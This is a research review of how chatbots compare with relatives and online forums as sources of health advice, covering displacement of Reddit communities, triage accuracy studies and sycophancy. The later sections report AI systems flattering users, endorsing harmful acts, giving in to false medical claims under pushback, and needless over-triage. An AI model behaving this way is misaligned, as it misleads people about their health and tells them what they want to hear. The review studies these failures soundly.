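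Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, found that activity declined at Stack Overflow but not in Reddit communities for software developers, using data up to March 2023. The decline at Stack Overflow was concentrated among newer users, which conflicts with Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' result. Burtch and colleagues suggested that Reddit's "social fabric" protected it, meaning that people go there partly for one another's company. If they are right, chatbots should displace families less than they displace any forum.

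Students also kept asking each other for help. *Do Students Still Ask Each Other?* (Koonchanok, 2026) examined Reddit communities for the SAT, the American college entrance test. Requests for other students to explain a problem did not drop when ChatGPT appeared, and requests for strategy advice grew faster than before. The study followed these communities over time without a comparison group, so other changes in the same months may explain the results. The results are still consistent with students taking some routine questions to the chatbot and asking their peers the questions that call for experience.

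Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) produced the most careful estimate in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*. They counted monthly posts in 26 communities where people ask for practical advice, including r/AskDocs for medical questions, and in 90 hobby communities such as knitting and houseplants. They then compared how much posting changed in each group between December 2021–May 2022 and the same six months a year later, so that any event affecting all of Reddit equally would cancel out. Posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby communities. This difference could be due to chance, but the margin of error rules out a relative fall of more than 3.4%.

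They then ran the same calculation at 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT did not exist and the true effect had to be zero. Some kinds of community had been drifting apart for years. Posts in "curiosity" communities such as r/explainlikeimfive fell by 18.3% relative to the hobby groups after ChatGPT's release, but they had already been falling by about 18% a year, so the drop is not clear evidence of replacement. Ibrahim and Zaki conclude that such drift could have produced every published estimate, including those that compared a community only with its own past. Their main comparison ends in May 2023, when few people used chatbots, but a longer one reaching to late 2025 also showed no decline in the advice communities. Posts there were 24% higher relative to the hobby groups, although changes in how Google displays Reddit may explain some of that. AI-detection software suggested that the share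 of machine-written posts had grown by only two or three percentage points more in the advice communities than in the hobby ones, which is probably too little to hide a large drop in posts by people.

These results are less informative about health than the presence of r/AskDocs suggests, because Ibrahim and Zaki give no separate figure for it and the other 25 communities cover subjects such as tax, cars and computers. Their group of 29 emotional support communities is closer to family conversations, since it includes communities for depression, anxiety, grief and giving up drinking. Posts there fell by about 2% relative to the hobby communities, but this shows very little because the same calculation at earlier dates gave results ranging from a 17% fall to a 27% rise.

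Direct evidence from health forums is even more limited. *Online Health-Seeking Behaviors and Information Needs Among Patients With Lymphoma in China* analysed more than 110,000 threads from a forum for people with lymphoma, a blood cancer, and their families. The number of people posting peaked in 2022–2023, when ChatGPT was released. However, the study had no comparison group, and ChatGPT is officially unavailable in China, so this forum is unlikely to show its effect.

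Kim, Parkhouse and Leung (2026), in *Health-Related Generative AI Use Alongside and Beyond Professional Care*, searched r/AskDocs and a ChatGPT users' community for posts written between November 2024 and October 2025. They analysed 291 posts in which people described using AI in relation to professional care. People had used it before seeing a clinician, while preparing for a visit, afterwards, and sometimes instead of seeing one. Everyone in the sample had also written to other people about it, so the posts show people using chatbots as well as talking to others, but leave out anyone who asked a chatbot and did not post about it.

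Results from strangers may not carry over to relatives, whom chatbots could replace either more or less readily. Ibrahim and Zaki note that substitution may differ where people know one another and asking can harm their reputation. Asking a husband about a lump also frightens him, and using a chatbot avoids that. But a forum member cannot help until someone posts, whereas a wife may notice that her husband looks ill, or a neighbour in Ibadan may knock on the door. A chatbot can answer the questions people would have asked their relatives, but it does not replace relatives who ask first. People who want advice from others with the same illness also still have a reason to look for them. In KFF's May 2026 survey, 36% of those who use social media for health gave this as a major reason.

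### Relatives who do the asking

Wojcik, Domienik-Karłowicz and Rulkiewicz (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Hidden Participant in Health-Seeking Networks*, propose adding the chatbot, which they call a "digital health alter", to the contacts in the Network Episode Model. In network research, an "alter" is anyone connected to the person under study, so the wife and the friend are both alters of the man with the tight chest. The chatbot is an alter only while someone is using it to interpret a health problem, talk or write about it, cope with the feelings it causes, prepare for an appointment or find care. It can be an alter without having influence, which depends on how much the person relies on the answer and on who else is available to help.

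Wojcik and colleagues submitted the proposal to a journal in July 2026. It is a framework with hypotheses to test and reports no data. Its most useful idea is a hidden pathway, in which a patient's conversation with AI shapes a later consultation without the doctor knowing about the conversation. Wojcik and colleagues describe this for clinicians, but it could happen just as easily at home. If the man says "it's only reflux" without mentioning where he got the idea, his wife hears it as his own judgement of his body and may give it more weight than she would give a chatbot's answer. If she has privately asked the same chatbot, they may take their agreement as confirmation.

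Calling the chatbot an alter would also change how researchers measure networks. People asked to name their contacts, as in the stroke study, would not normally list a chatbot. If researchers did include it, it would look like a valuable outsider, because a contact who knows none of the others lowers a network's constraint. However, its information about the patient would be limited to what the patient chose to type.

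Mediation is clearest in the usage data when one person asks on behalf of another. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) used automated classifiers to analyse more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot from around the world in January 2026. About one in seven conversations about symptoms or an existing condition concerned someone other than the user, such as a child, an ageing parent or a partner. In conversations about emotional wellbeing, 7.6% concerned a dependent and 7.8% somebody else. In all these cases, any answer that reached the patient went through the member of their lay network who had consulted the chatbot.

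Questions about symptoms and emotional wellbeing made up a larger share of health conversations at night. *Health Check*, Microsoft AI's summary of the same research, suggests that the share of symptom questions rises because doctors, pharmacists, relatives and friends are hard to reach at night. That would be a mild form of replacement, with the chatbot standing in for relatives or friends who are asleep. The evidence for it is weak, partly because nobody asked users whether they had someone they would otherwise have woken. Emotional wellbeing rose from 3.4% of health queries in the daytime to 5.2% at night, but part of that rise must reflect the drop in paperwork and academic questions after working hours.

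In some countries, women are more likely than men to ask chatbots about a dependent's health. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, collected the full chat histories of 1,252 volunteers from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and found 15,555 health conversations. In Nigeria, 11% of women's health conversations were about a dependent, compared with 1% of men's. The figures were 9% and 4% in Pakistan, 6% and 1% in Brazil, and 3% for both in India. Most of the women behind the gap were aged 26 to 35, when many people have small children. The volunteers came from a crowdsourcing platform and were not representative of their countries, but the researchers could see what they had typed and did not have to rely on their memory.

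Relatives were looking up health information for one another in search engines before they had chatbots. In the internet survey of 607 women, 13% of those who had looked for health information had most recently done so for someone else, and another 13% for themselves and someone else together. Asking on someone else's behalf is also not always mediation in the full sense. A baby with a rash could not have consulted anyone, whereas a father with a question about his tablets might have asked his daughter what she thought and received ChatGPT's answer through her. The category "dependent" covers both cases, and the two usage studies do not record whether the person who was ill knew that anyone had asked.

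There is even less evidence on mediation in the opposite direction, where people ask a chatbot to check a relative's opinion. Both studies classify conversations by purpose and by whose health they concern, but neither has a category for questions like "my mother says it's nothing, is she right?" Researchers with donated chat histories could count such messages and check whether people who send many of them keep asking their relatives for advice.

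## How well chatbots interpret symptoms described by ordinary people

Someone advising on a symptom has to judge what may be causing it and how soon it needs care, as the wife and the friend did in the chest case. The second judgment is called triage. Under-triage is advising too little urgency, such as telling someone with a heart attack to go to bed, and over-triage is advising too much, such as sending someone with indigestion to hospital.

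Chatbots usually name the right illness when a doctor has written the description and included all the relevant details. The results are much worse when ordinary people decide what to type and how to interpret the answer.

### A randomized trial with 1,298 people

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine being ill at home and decide what to do. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, with conditions ranging from a common cold to gallstones and a blood clot in the lung. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. The doctors all agreed on the right response to each scenario, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

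The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group used the chatbot GPT-4o from OpenAI, another used Llama 3 from Meta, and a third used Command R+ from Cohere. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Participants then chose one of the five steps and named the conditions they had in mind. Each group gave 600 answers.

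When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right step 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right step in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right step about as often as the chatbot users, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which works out to a little under half of its answers. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

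Even when the models worked alone and had all the facts, they chose the wrong level of urgency more than 40% of the time, so a chatbot that correctly identifies an illness may still misjudge how soon it needs treatment.

Most of the gap between the models and their users arose in their conversations. A relevant condition appeared in only 66% to 73% of the chats, although the models named one more than 90% of the time when working alone. In 16 of 30 chats the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and the user added more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. One person with the gallstones scenario never mentioned where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

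Users also had trouble choosing among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions in users' final lists, 38.7% were correct, which is hardly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

Two people described the cinema headache to GPT-4o, and both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. These are signs of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. GPT-4o advised one of them to lie down in a dark room and the other, who had also said that the headache came on suddenly, to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues treat this as an example of inconsistent answers to similar messages, but the sudden onset is the detail a doctor would ask about. Friends sitting with the person at the cinema would already have known it.

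The trial is a limited guide to what happens at home. The participants were not in pain or afraid, and they had a written description of their symptoms to copy from, which real patients lack. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, so the models are now several generations old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but are unsure whether people using them would do better.

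Tests of newer models often do not involve human users. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three such models on questions about breathing problems. Under-triage rates were 4.7% for ChatGPT-5.5, 9.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 13.3% for Grok 4.1, rising to 8%, 16% and 22% in high-risk cases. Such tests do not measure whether users will supply the right facts or choose the right suggestion. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with patients simulated by another language model, the simulated patients did better than the real participants, and their scores barely predicted which scenarios real people would find hard.

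### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, had tested how well it judged how urgently patients needed care. Doctors wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and medical history and one that added findings such as blood results. The researchers ran each of the 60 versions in 16 variations, for 960 responses. The variations changed the patient's race and sex, whether the message mentioned an obstacle such as lack of insurance, and whether it mentioned somebody else's opinion of the symptoms.

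ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department. Three physicians had set the correct levels. In 30 "clear" vignettes only one level was right, and in 30 "edge" vignettes two neighbouring levels were reasonable.

In the clear vignettes, 33 of ChatGPT Health's 64 responses to emergencies (52%) recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. For problems that needed only monitoring at home, 83 of 128 responses recommended more care than necessary, mostly a routine appointment, and none recommended the emergency department.

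The 52% figure comes from only two illnesses. One was a worsening asthma attack, which accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. The other was diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people short of insulin. In the asthma case, the chatbot's explanations mentioned the warning signs but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. The researchers later added four textbook emergencies: stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a tear in the body's main artery. ChatGPT Health sent all 128 of these cases to the emergency department. One reviewer in the journal's *Peer Review File* concluded that the model seemed to handle emergencies better than the paper had first suggested.

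The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports results for vignettes that gave only symptoms, which are closer to ordinary use because few people typing at home have blood results. In these vignettes, ChatGPT Health under-triaged asthma in 15 of 16 responses but diabetic ketoacidosis in none of 16. It over-triaged minor problems in 61 of 64 responses. For a young man with a three-day sore throat and a slight fever, it usually advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. ChatGPT Health would therefore mostly be needlessly cautious with users who have minor complaints, and it might understate the urgency of a slowly worsening emergency.

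### When the user mentions a friend's opinion

Half of the messages in the ChatGPT Health test included a remark from someone else, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious." This is one of the few tests of how a chatbot responds when a user passes on a friend's opinion.

In the edge vignettes, the recommendation shifted to a different level in 8 of 240 responses without such a remark and in 32 of 240 with one. The odds of a shift, meaning the number of responses that shifted divided by the number that did not, were 8 to 232 (about 0.034) without a remark and 32 to 208 (about 0.154) with one. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an odds ratio of about 4.5. Ramaswamy and colleagues report a higher ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6) because their statistical model compares responses to the same vignette, which raises the ratio when some vignettes shift much more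 easily than others. The confidence interval is wide because few responses shifted.

The share of responses that shifted rose from 3.3% to 13.3% when a friend's remark was included. A shift was therefore about four times as likely, not 11.7 times, even though the odds ratio was 11.7. About 87% of the responses with a remark did not shift.

Some of the remarks from friends or family were false alarms, although the paper's abstract describes them as playing down the symptoms. The analysis combined these false alarms with the reassuring remarks. Of all 40 shifts, 21 were towards less urgent care, barely more than half, which the abstract reports as most of them. Of the 32 shifts that followed a remark, 30 stayed within the range that the physicians considered acceptable. In the clear vignettes, remarks had no statistically significant effect on under-triage.

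The finding is therefore good evidence that someone else's opinion can tip a borderline recommendation, but weak evidence that reassuring relatives make chatbots dangerous. Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user, is one possible cause. But a relative's opinion should sometimes change an adviser's mind. If the man with the tight chest types that his wife thinks he looks grey, he is reporting something she saw, whereas "My friend said it's nothing serious" contains no observation. It would be useful to test whether chatbots treat the two remarks differently.

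### OpenAI's objection and the replication

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios." According to Medical Economics, the company said it built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not to give a single recommendation from a single message. The researchers' prompt did rule out such questions by telling the chatbot to choose a level even if it would normally ask for more information. Ramaswamy and colleagues reply that their tidy descriptions made the test easier, because real users leave things out.

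Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, investigated how much of chatbots' measured triage failure came from the test format. Their first experiment gave newly written scenarios to five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In the asthma scenario, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 trials when it had to answer with a letter from A to D, and in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 of 25 trials to all 25. Anthropic's two Claude models recommended emergency care every time in both formats.

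In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers reported only this experiment and blamed the format, "not model capability", in the title. They then tested six models on Ramaswamy and colleagues' 60 vignettes and got a different result. They gave the models the original wording and a version rewritten in a patient's voice, and had them answer each with a letter or in prose. The table shows the under-triage rate on the four emergency vignettes that produced the 52% figure.

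| Wording of the emergency vignettes | Model answers with a letter | Model answers in prose |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 17% | 35% |
| Rewritten in a patient's voice | 21% | 50% |

Prose answers now appeared to do worse than letter answers. Fraile Navarro and colleagues dropped the claim that natural conversation rescues triage and changed their paper's title. They argue that much of the apparent failure comes from converting a paragraph of advice into one of four levels. Every prose answer that counted as under-triage recommended seeing a doctor the same day. For diabetic ketoacidosis without blood results, the typical answer named the condition and told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, see a doctor that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not measure them. Two language models scored many of these answers as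 "within 24 to 48 hours". A doctor who reviewed a sample of the answers also doubted that the asthma patient had to go straight to an emergency department, although the original test counted anything less as a failure.

The replication did not include ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in the researchers' region. It shows that the 52% should not be taken as the rate at which chatbots miss emergencies, because the figure depends heavily on two illnesses and on how testers record the answer. The replication only partly supports OpenAI, because the models still rated the symptoms-only asthma case below an emergency in most trials in every format, and neither study let the models ask a question and receive a reply.

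Conditional advice also leaves the user to check the condition and decide what to do. About 60% of the prose answers made going to hospital depend on information the model did not have, such as a glucose reading. A careful patient with a meter could follow that advice safely, but people in Bean and colleagues' trial did poorly at turning a chatbot's answer into a decision.

People may not follow even a plain instruction from a triage tool. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, includes a study in which 53% of the patients a tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours.

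### Psychiatric emergencies

In psychiatric cases, chatbots have mostly erred by treating symptoms as too urgent. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, tested 15 chatbots on 112 vignettes about problems such as depression, psychosis, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. Of the chatbots' 786 errors, 763 overstated the urgency. The chatbots under-triaged emergencies in 23 of 415 responses, or 5.5% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%), each time by recommending an assessment within 24 to 48 hours.

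The chatbots did worst on cases that called for an assessment within a week, choosing the right level of urgency for only 19.6% and a more urgent one for 80.4%. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies also tended to overstate urgency more often, so some of their safety came from recommending more urgent care in general. Clinicians disagreed most about the middle levels, so some of these errors may be matters of opinion. The pattern was similar when the researchers let the chatbots recommend next steps in a sentence instead of choosing one of the four levels.

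In about a quarter of the trials, the message came from somebody other than the patient, such as a relative. The researchers included these because a person who is confused or manic may not ask for help. A relative may then be the only one who can describe the problem to a chatbot. Similarly, in the Montreal study of psychiatric care, it was families who recognised that something was wrong.

A language model wrote the messages, which had a median length of 564 words and included every fact needed for the right answer, so they were much more complete than most people's would be. Several of the researchers work for Microsoft, which makes the Copilot chatbot, and two of them own Microsoft stock. Another benchmark, *Large language models for late-life depression*, found more under-triage than over-triage. ChatGPT under-triaged 10% of its cases, Gemini 15.6% and the Chinese chatbot Doubao 22.2%,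 while over-triage ranged from 7.8% to 11.1%. Chatbots therefore do not always lean toward over-triage in mental illness, and results seem to depend on the cases and the chatbots.

ChatGPT Health also gave inconsistent warnings about suicide. Ramaswamy and colleagues told it about a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. A crisis helpline banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when the researchers added normal blood results. Those results have no bearing on suicide risk, and a worried sister would be unlikely to find them reassuring.

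### Asking for what the user left out

A doctor deals with incomplete descriptions by asking questions. Relatives need to ask fewer because they already know much about the patient. The wife in the chest case knew what her husband had eaten, how he normally looked and how likely he was to play things down. A chatbot has only the user's description unless it asks for more.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between the tidy cases in most tests and the stage when a patient's problem is not yet clearly defined. It proposes scoring models on whether they ask the key questions first and whether they correct an unsafe plan, which Ramaswamy and colleagues' format could not measure.

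*Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes the "Wayfinding AI", a chatbot that Google researchers built for this purpose from the Gemini 2.5 Flash model. In an early round of interviews, 8 of 10 people preferred a version that asked questions for several turns before answering. In the next round, the chatbot placed its questions within long answers, and only 1 of 10 people replied to them directly. One participant thought the questions were rhetorical. The researchers therefore put the questions and the answer in separate columns.

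In one study, 130 Americans discussed a health question of their own with both the Wayfinding AI and ordinary Gemini, in random order. The Wayfinding AI asked a specific question in 88% of its first replies, compared with 8% for Gemini. People trying to find the cause of a symptom had longer conversations with the Wayfinding AI, averaging about five turns instead of three. Participants rated it more helpful and better tailored to their situation, but showed no clear preference for which to use next time.

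Sayres and colleagues did not measure whether anyone reached a more accurate conclusion, and people may like a chatbot that does not improve their accuracy. In Bean and colleagues' trial, people who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical questions, although they had done no better. The Google study also changed the layout and the questioning together, so it cannot show which change people liked. Sayres and colleagues cite other research in which instructing models to ask clarifying questions made their performance worse. Asking questions is a plausible way to fix the failures in Bean and colleagues' trial, but so far there is evidence only that people like it.

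### Chatbots compared with other people

*When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Chahal and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with human advisers using 50 posts from a Reddit community where people ask for help with self-discipline. For each post, it compared the top-rated comment and another highly rated one with replies written by OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5. People who give advice for a living, such as teachers, counsellors and fitness coaches, rated the four replies without knowing who or what had written them. They ranked both models' replies above the best human comment, and by a wider margin when they considered long-term benefit. GPT-4o, the older model, scored higher than GPT-5 on every measure except avoiding flattery.

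The result shows that chatbots can write advice that experienced readers prefer to a popular stranger's, but not that they interpret symptoms better than relatives do. The posts were not about illness, and the raters did not have the problems described. The human advisers had never met the person asking and had read only the same few paragraphs as the model, so they lacked the knowledge a spouse or sister would have.

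None of these studies compares a chatbot with an actual relative. Bean and colleagues' control group could have asked someone at home, but most went online. There is evidence that relatives sometimes delay care, but it does not include a comparable rate of delay for people who asked a chatbot about the same symptoms.

A fair comparison would need advisers whom people really consult. Researchers could recruit couples or pairs of close friends, give one member of each pair a scenario, and randomly assign that person to talk to the other member, a current chatbot, both or neither. Doctors who did not know which adviser a person had used would then score the decisions for under-triage and over-triage. A written scenario would still put partners and friends at a disadvantage, because they could not see grey skin or notice that someone had stopped eating. Filmed actors might help, but partners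 and friends could not compare an actor with how the person they know normally looks.

Following real illnesses would solve that problem but create others. Researchers could not ethically forbid someone with chest pain to talk to family, but they could encourage some people to try a chatbot first for new symptoms and then follow everyone until diagnosis. Such a study would have to be very large. If one new symptom in 200 needed emergency care, 10,000 episodes would include only about 50 emergencies to divide among the groups. The study would also have to record who first raised the subject, because counting only people who asked for advice would leave out those whose relatives spoke first.

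## Pressure to get help and practical support

The man with the tight chest never asks his wife whether he should see a doctor. She notices his colour, tells him to ring someone, and keeps pressing him when he says it is nothing. Relatives often step in like this without being asked, whereas a chatbot usually gives advice only when someone asks for it.

### Conversations that patients had not planned

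Cornford and Cornford (1999), a general practitioner (GP) and a nurse in Middlesbrough, northern England, studied how often conversations with family and friends lead people to the doctor. Their paper's title, "I'm only here because of my family", is a remark they thought GPs should take seriously. They interviewed 101 people who had recently seen a GP about a new symptom, 38 of them on behalf of a child. All but one had talked to somebody first, and the average was 3.6 people.

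Few patients had set out to get advice. Nearly half of the conversations came up in passing, and in nearly a third the other person already knew about the problem. Only about 9% were with someone the patient thought had some expertise. Patients had expected nothing from 140 of the 365 conversations, and someone who expects nothing from mentioning a symptom has little reason to type it into a chatbot.

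Seventeen patients said they would not have seen the doctor without at least one of these conversations, and another 55 said a conversation had been of some importance. "Some importance" could mean that the patient went sooner, with more confidence, or later, so the conversations did not lead all 72 patients to go sooner.

Patients rated 48 of 68 conversations with a partner (71%) as important to their decision, compared with 61 of 295 conversations with other people (21%). The most common advice was to see the doctor. Patients received it 210 times and said it played no part in their decision 109 of those times. A chatbot can give the same advice, but patients often disregarded it even when it came from people they knew.

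Everyone in the study had eventually gone to the doctor, so it missed people whose partners had talked them out of going. Only 25 of the 101 participants were men, so the study is weak evidence about the common belief that wives send reluctant husbands to the doctor.

### Spouses' influence on men

Interviews with men give that idea some support. In *The mediation of social influences on smoking cessation*, an interview study about lung cancer, partners and spouses had the most influence on when people sought help, while neighbours had little unless they were also close friends. One man with lung cancer said he had been "bullied into going by somebody else in the end" and would probably have waited longer without that pressure. In *Treatment-Seeking Behavior Among Male Civil Servants in Northeastern Malaysia*, a few men needed no persuading, and the rest needed a wife or friends to persuade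 them. Several said they sought treatment sooner than their wives did, which surprised the researchers.

These accounts show that pressure works on some men, but not how often. A man diagnosed with cancer has good reason to remember who made him see a doctor, while a man whose wife agreed that his cough was nothing may have forgotten the conversation. Alonzo's finding that spouses took longer than colleagues to call for help with chest pain also suggests that closeness can delay care as well as encourage it. A wife who has pressed her husband for weeks about a cough may still let him persuade her not to call an ambulance.

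### How a chatbot responds to resistance

When a man tells his wife that he is fine, she is still in the room and can see his face. A chatbot has only what he types, and he can close it if he dislikes the answer.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) suggests that Claude is more likely to be sycophantic when users disagree with it. The company sampled a million conversations with Claude from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health and wellness was the most common subject, at 27%. An automated grader found sycophancy in 9% of these 38,000 conversations, and in 18% of those where users pushed back. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships, where users pushed back most often and Claude had heard only one side of the story.

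The percentages are rough because the grader was a Claude model and staff checked only a small subset of its decisions by hand. The rise under pressure still matters because what Zola called sanctioning depends on persisting when the other person resists. A sycophantic chatbot becomes more likely to give way, while the wife in the chest case becomes more insistent after her husband's first refusal.

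### Training on users' approval

Developers build a chatbot by training a language model to predict text, then showing it examples of good answers, and then using reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training adjusts the model to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. If the score partly reflects whether users liked an answer, and users like being agreed with, the model will learn to agree more.

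The man with the tight chest might give a thumbs-up to an answer that attributes the tightness to reflux and a thumbs-down to one that tells him to call an ambulance. He would rate both before anyone knows whether he is having a heart attack, so his ratings would favor the reassuring answer whether or not it is correct.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that led it to validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge them into impulsive actions. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores used in training, and it concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the main score that limited sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that something was off, but OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like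 it. It began to withdraw the update three days later.

The main cause of sycophancy is probably something other than users' approval. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of open models after each stage of training. Before any training on preferred answers, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% as high as they were afterward. This training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues attribute most of the sycophancy to the earlier stages, including the example answers that developers choose. Their models were small, and they did not study ratings from users of a live product, so OpenAI's explanation of its own failure may still be right.

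In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) also found that people's preference for agreement was weaker than the usual explanation assumes. In three collections of answers that people had compared, they preferred the more agreeable answer more often, but only by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the preference was often strongest when the user was right.

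Sycophancy can also arise without user ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write scoring criteria for good qualities such as supportiveness, and some rewarded answers that validated the user's views. They trained a small model on 20 sets of criteria that favoured such qualities and 20 that favoured the opposite. Training on the first group led to inappropriate agreement 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the second. The researchers had picked qualities likely to cause sycophancy, so the difference shows that it can happen, but not how common it is.

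### How agreement affects the user

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared how often 11 chatbot models and human advisers endorsed what a person had done or planned to do. On everyday advice questions, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was about 48 percentage points higher. On 2,000 Reddit posts where other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

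The paper reports that AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans". This seems to be the average of those three results, and so a gap in percentage points, since a relative increase from the zero human rate on the Reddit posts is undefined. The human answers were crowdsourced, and strangers online may well be blunter than relatives, so the gap between a chatbot and a husband or sister could be smaller.

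The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be wrong, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set up to be either sycophantic or not. After eight exchanges, those with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more "in the right" than the others, or about one point higher on a seven-point scale. They were also 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where people who read the supportive reply felt 43% to 62% more in the right and were 21% to 28% less willing to make repairs.

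When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received supportive ones. But participants rated the supportive replies as better and were 13% more likely to say they would return for similar advice. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI or from a person did not significantly change its effect on their judgment. The experiments measured people's intentions immediately afterwards and did not include a neutral reply for comparison.

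None of the disputes was about illness, but families argue about symptoms too. If the husband with hay fever in Freidson's study had asked a chatbot whether his wife was fussing, a sycophantic answer might have weakened the one source of pressure that eventually got him treated. Cheng and colleagues also found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or their point of view.

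### Sycophancy in 2026 models

Most researchers test chatbots through developer interfaces, which may underestimate the sycophancy that the public sees. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, sent the same Reddit disputes to four chatbots through both the developer interface and the consumer one. They scored how often the chatbots validated the user, softened criticism, accepted the user's framing, and sided with both parties when each told their own version of the dispute. Averaged over these measures, the rate was higher in the consumer version than through the developer interface for ChatGPT-5.3 (81.6% against 63.6%), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (63.8% against 45.4%) and Gemini 3 Flash (57.4% against 47.1%). It was lower in the consumer version for the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek (60.5% against 68.3%). Some of what the researchers counted,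 such as gentle wording, can be ordinary tact.

Studies have found that chatbots also give in to users on medical facts. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), models changed their leading diagnosis to match a patient's mistaken belief in 23.2% of cases, and in 32.1% when the belief was close to the truth. Most of the changes came after the patient's first objection. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) found that models accepted false medical claims nearly three times as often when users challenged an answer as when the claim was in the original question.

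Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, tested models on 100 questions with a false assumption. A language model played a confident but mistaken user who argued for up to 25 turns and never backed down. When this user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by their weight, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave in at the twelfth turn. The table shows how often each model endorsed the false claim or failed to give the correct answer at the outset, which happened in 2% to 8% of cases.

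| Model | Within 5 turns | Within 10 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 97% |

Few real users would argue about traffic lights for 25 turns, but a frightened person might well argue that long about a lump. Appeals to emotion worked best, weakening the model's position in 44.3% of the turns that used them. When models with visible reasoning gave in, that reasoning often still contained the correct answer.

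Developers can reduce sycophancy, but a firmer chatbot may put people off. A spouse can also be discouraging or moralise, but people can end a chat more easily than a conversation with a spouse. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on invented relationship conversations in which users pushed back, and its sycophancy rate on relationship questions was half that of the previous version, although other changes to the model may have contributed. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, meaning discouraging, dismissive or moralising ones.

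### What memory, reminders and agents could take over

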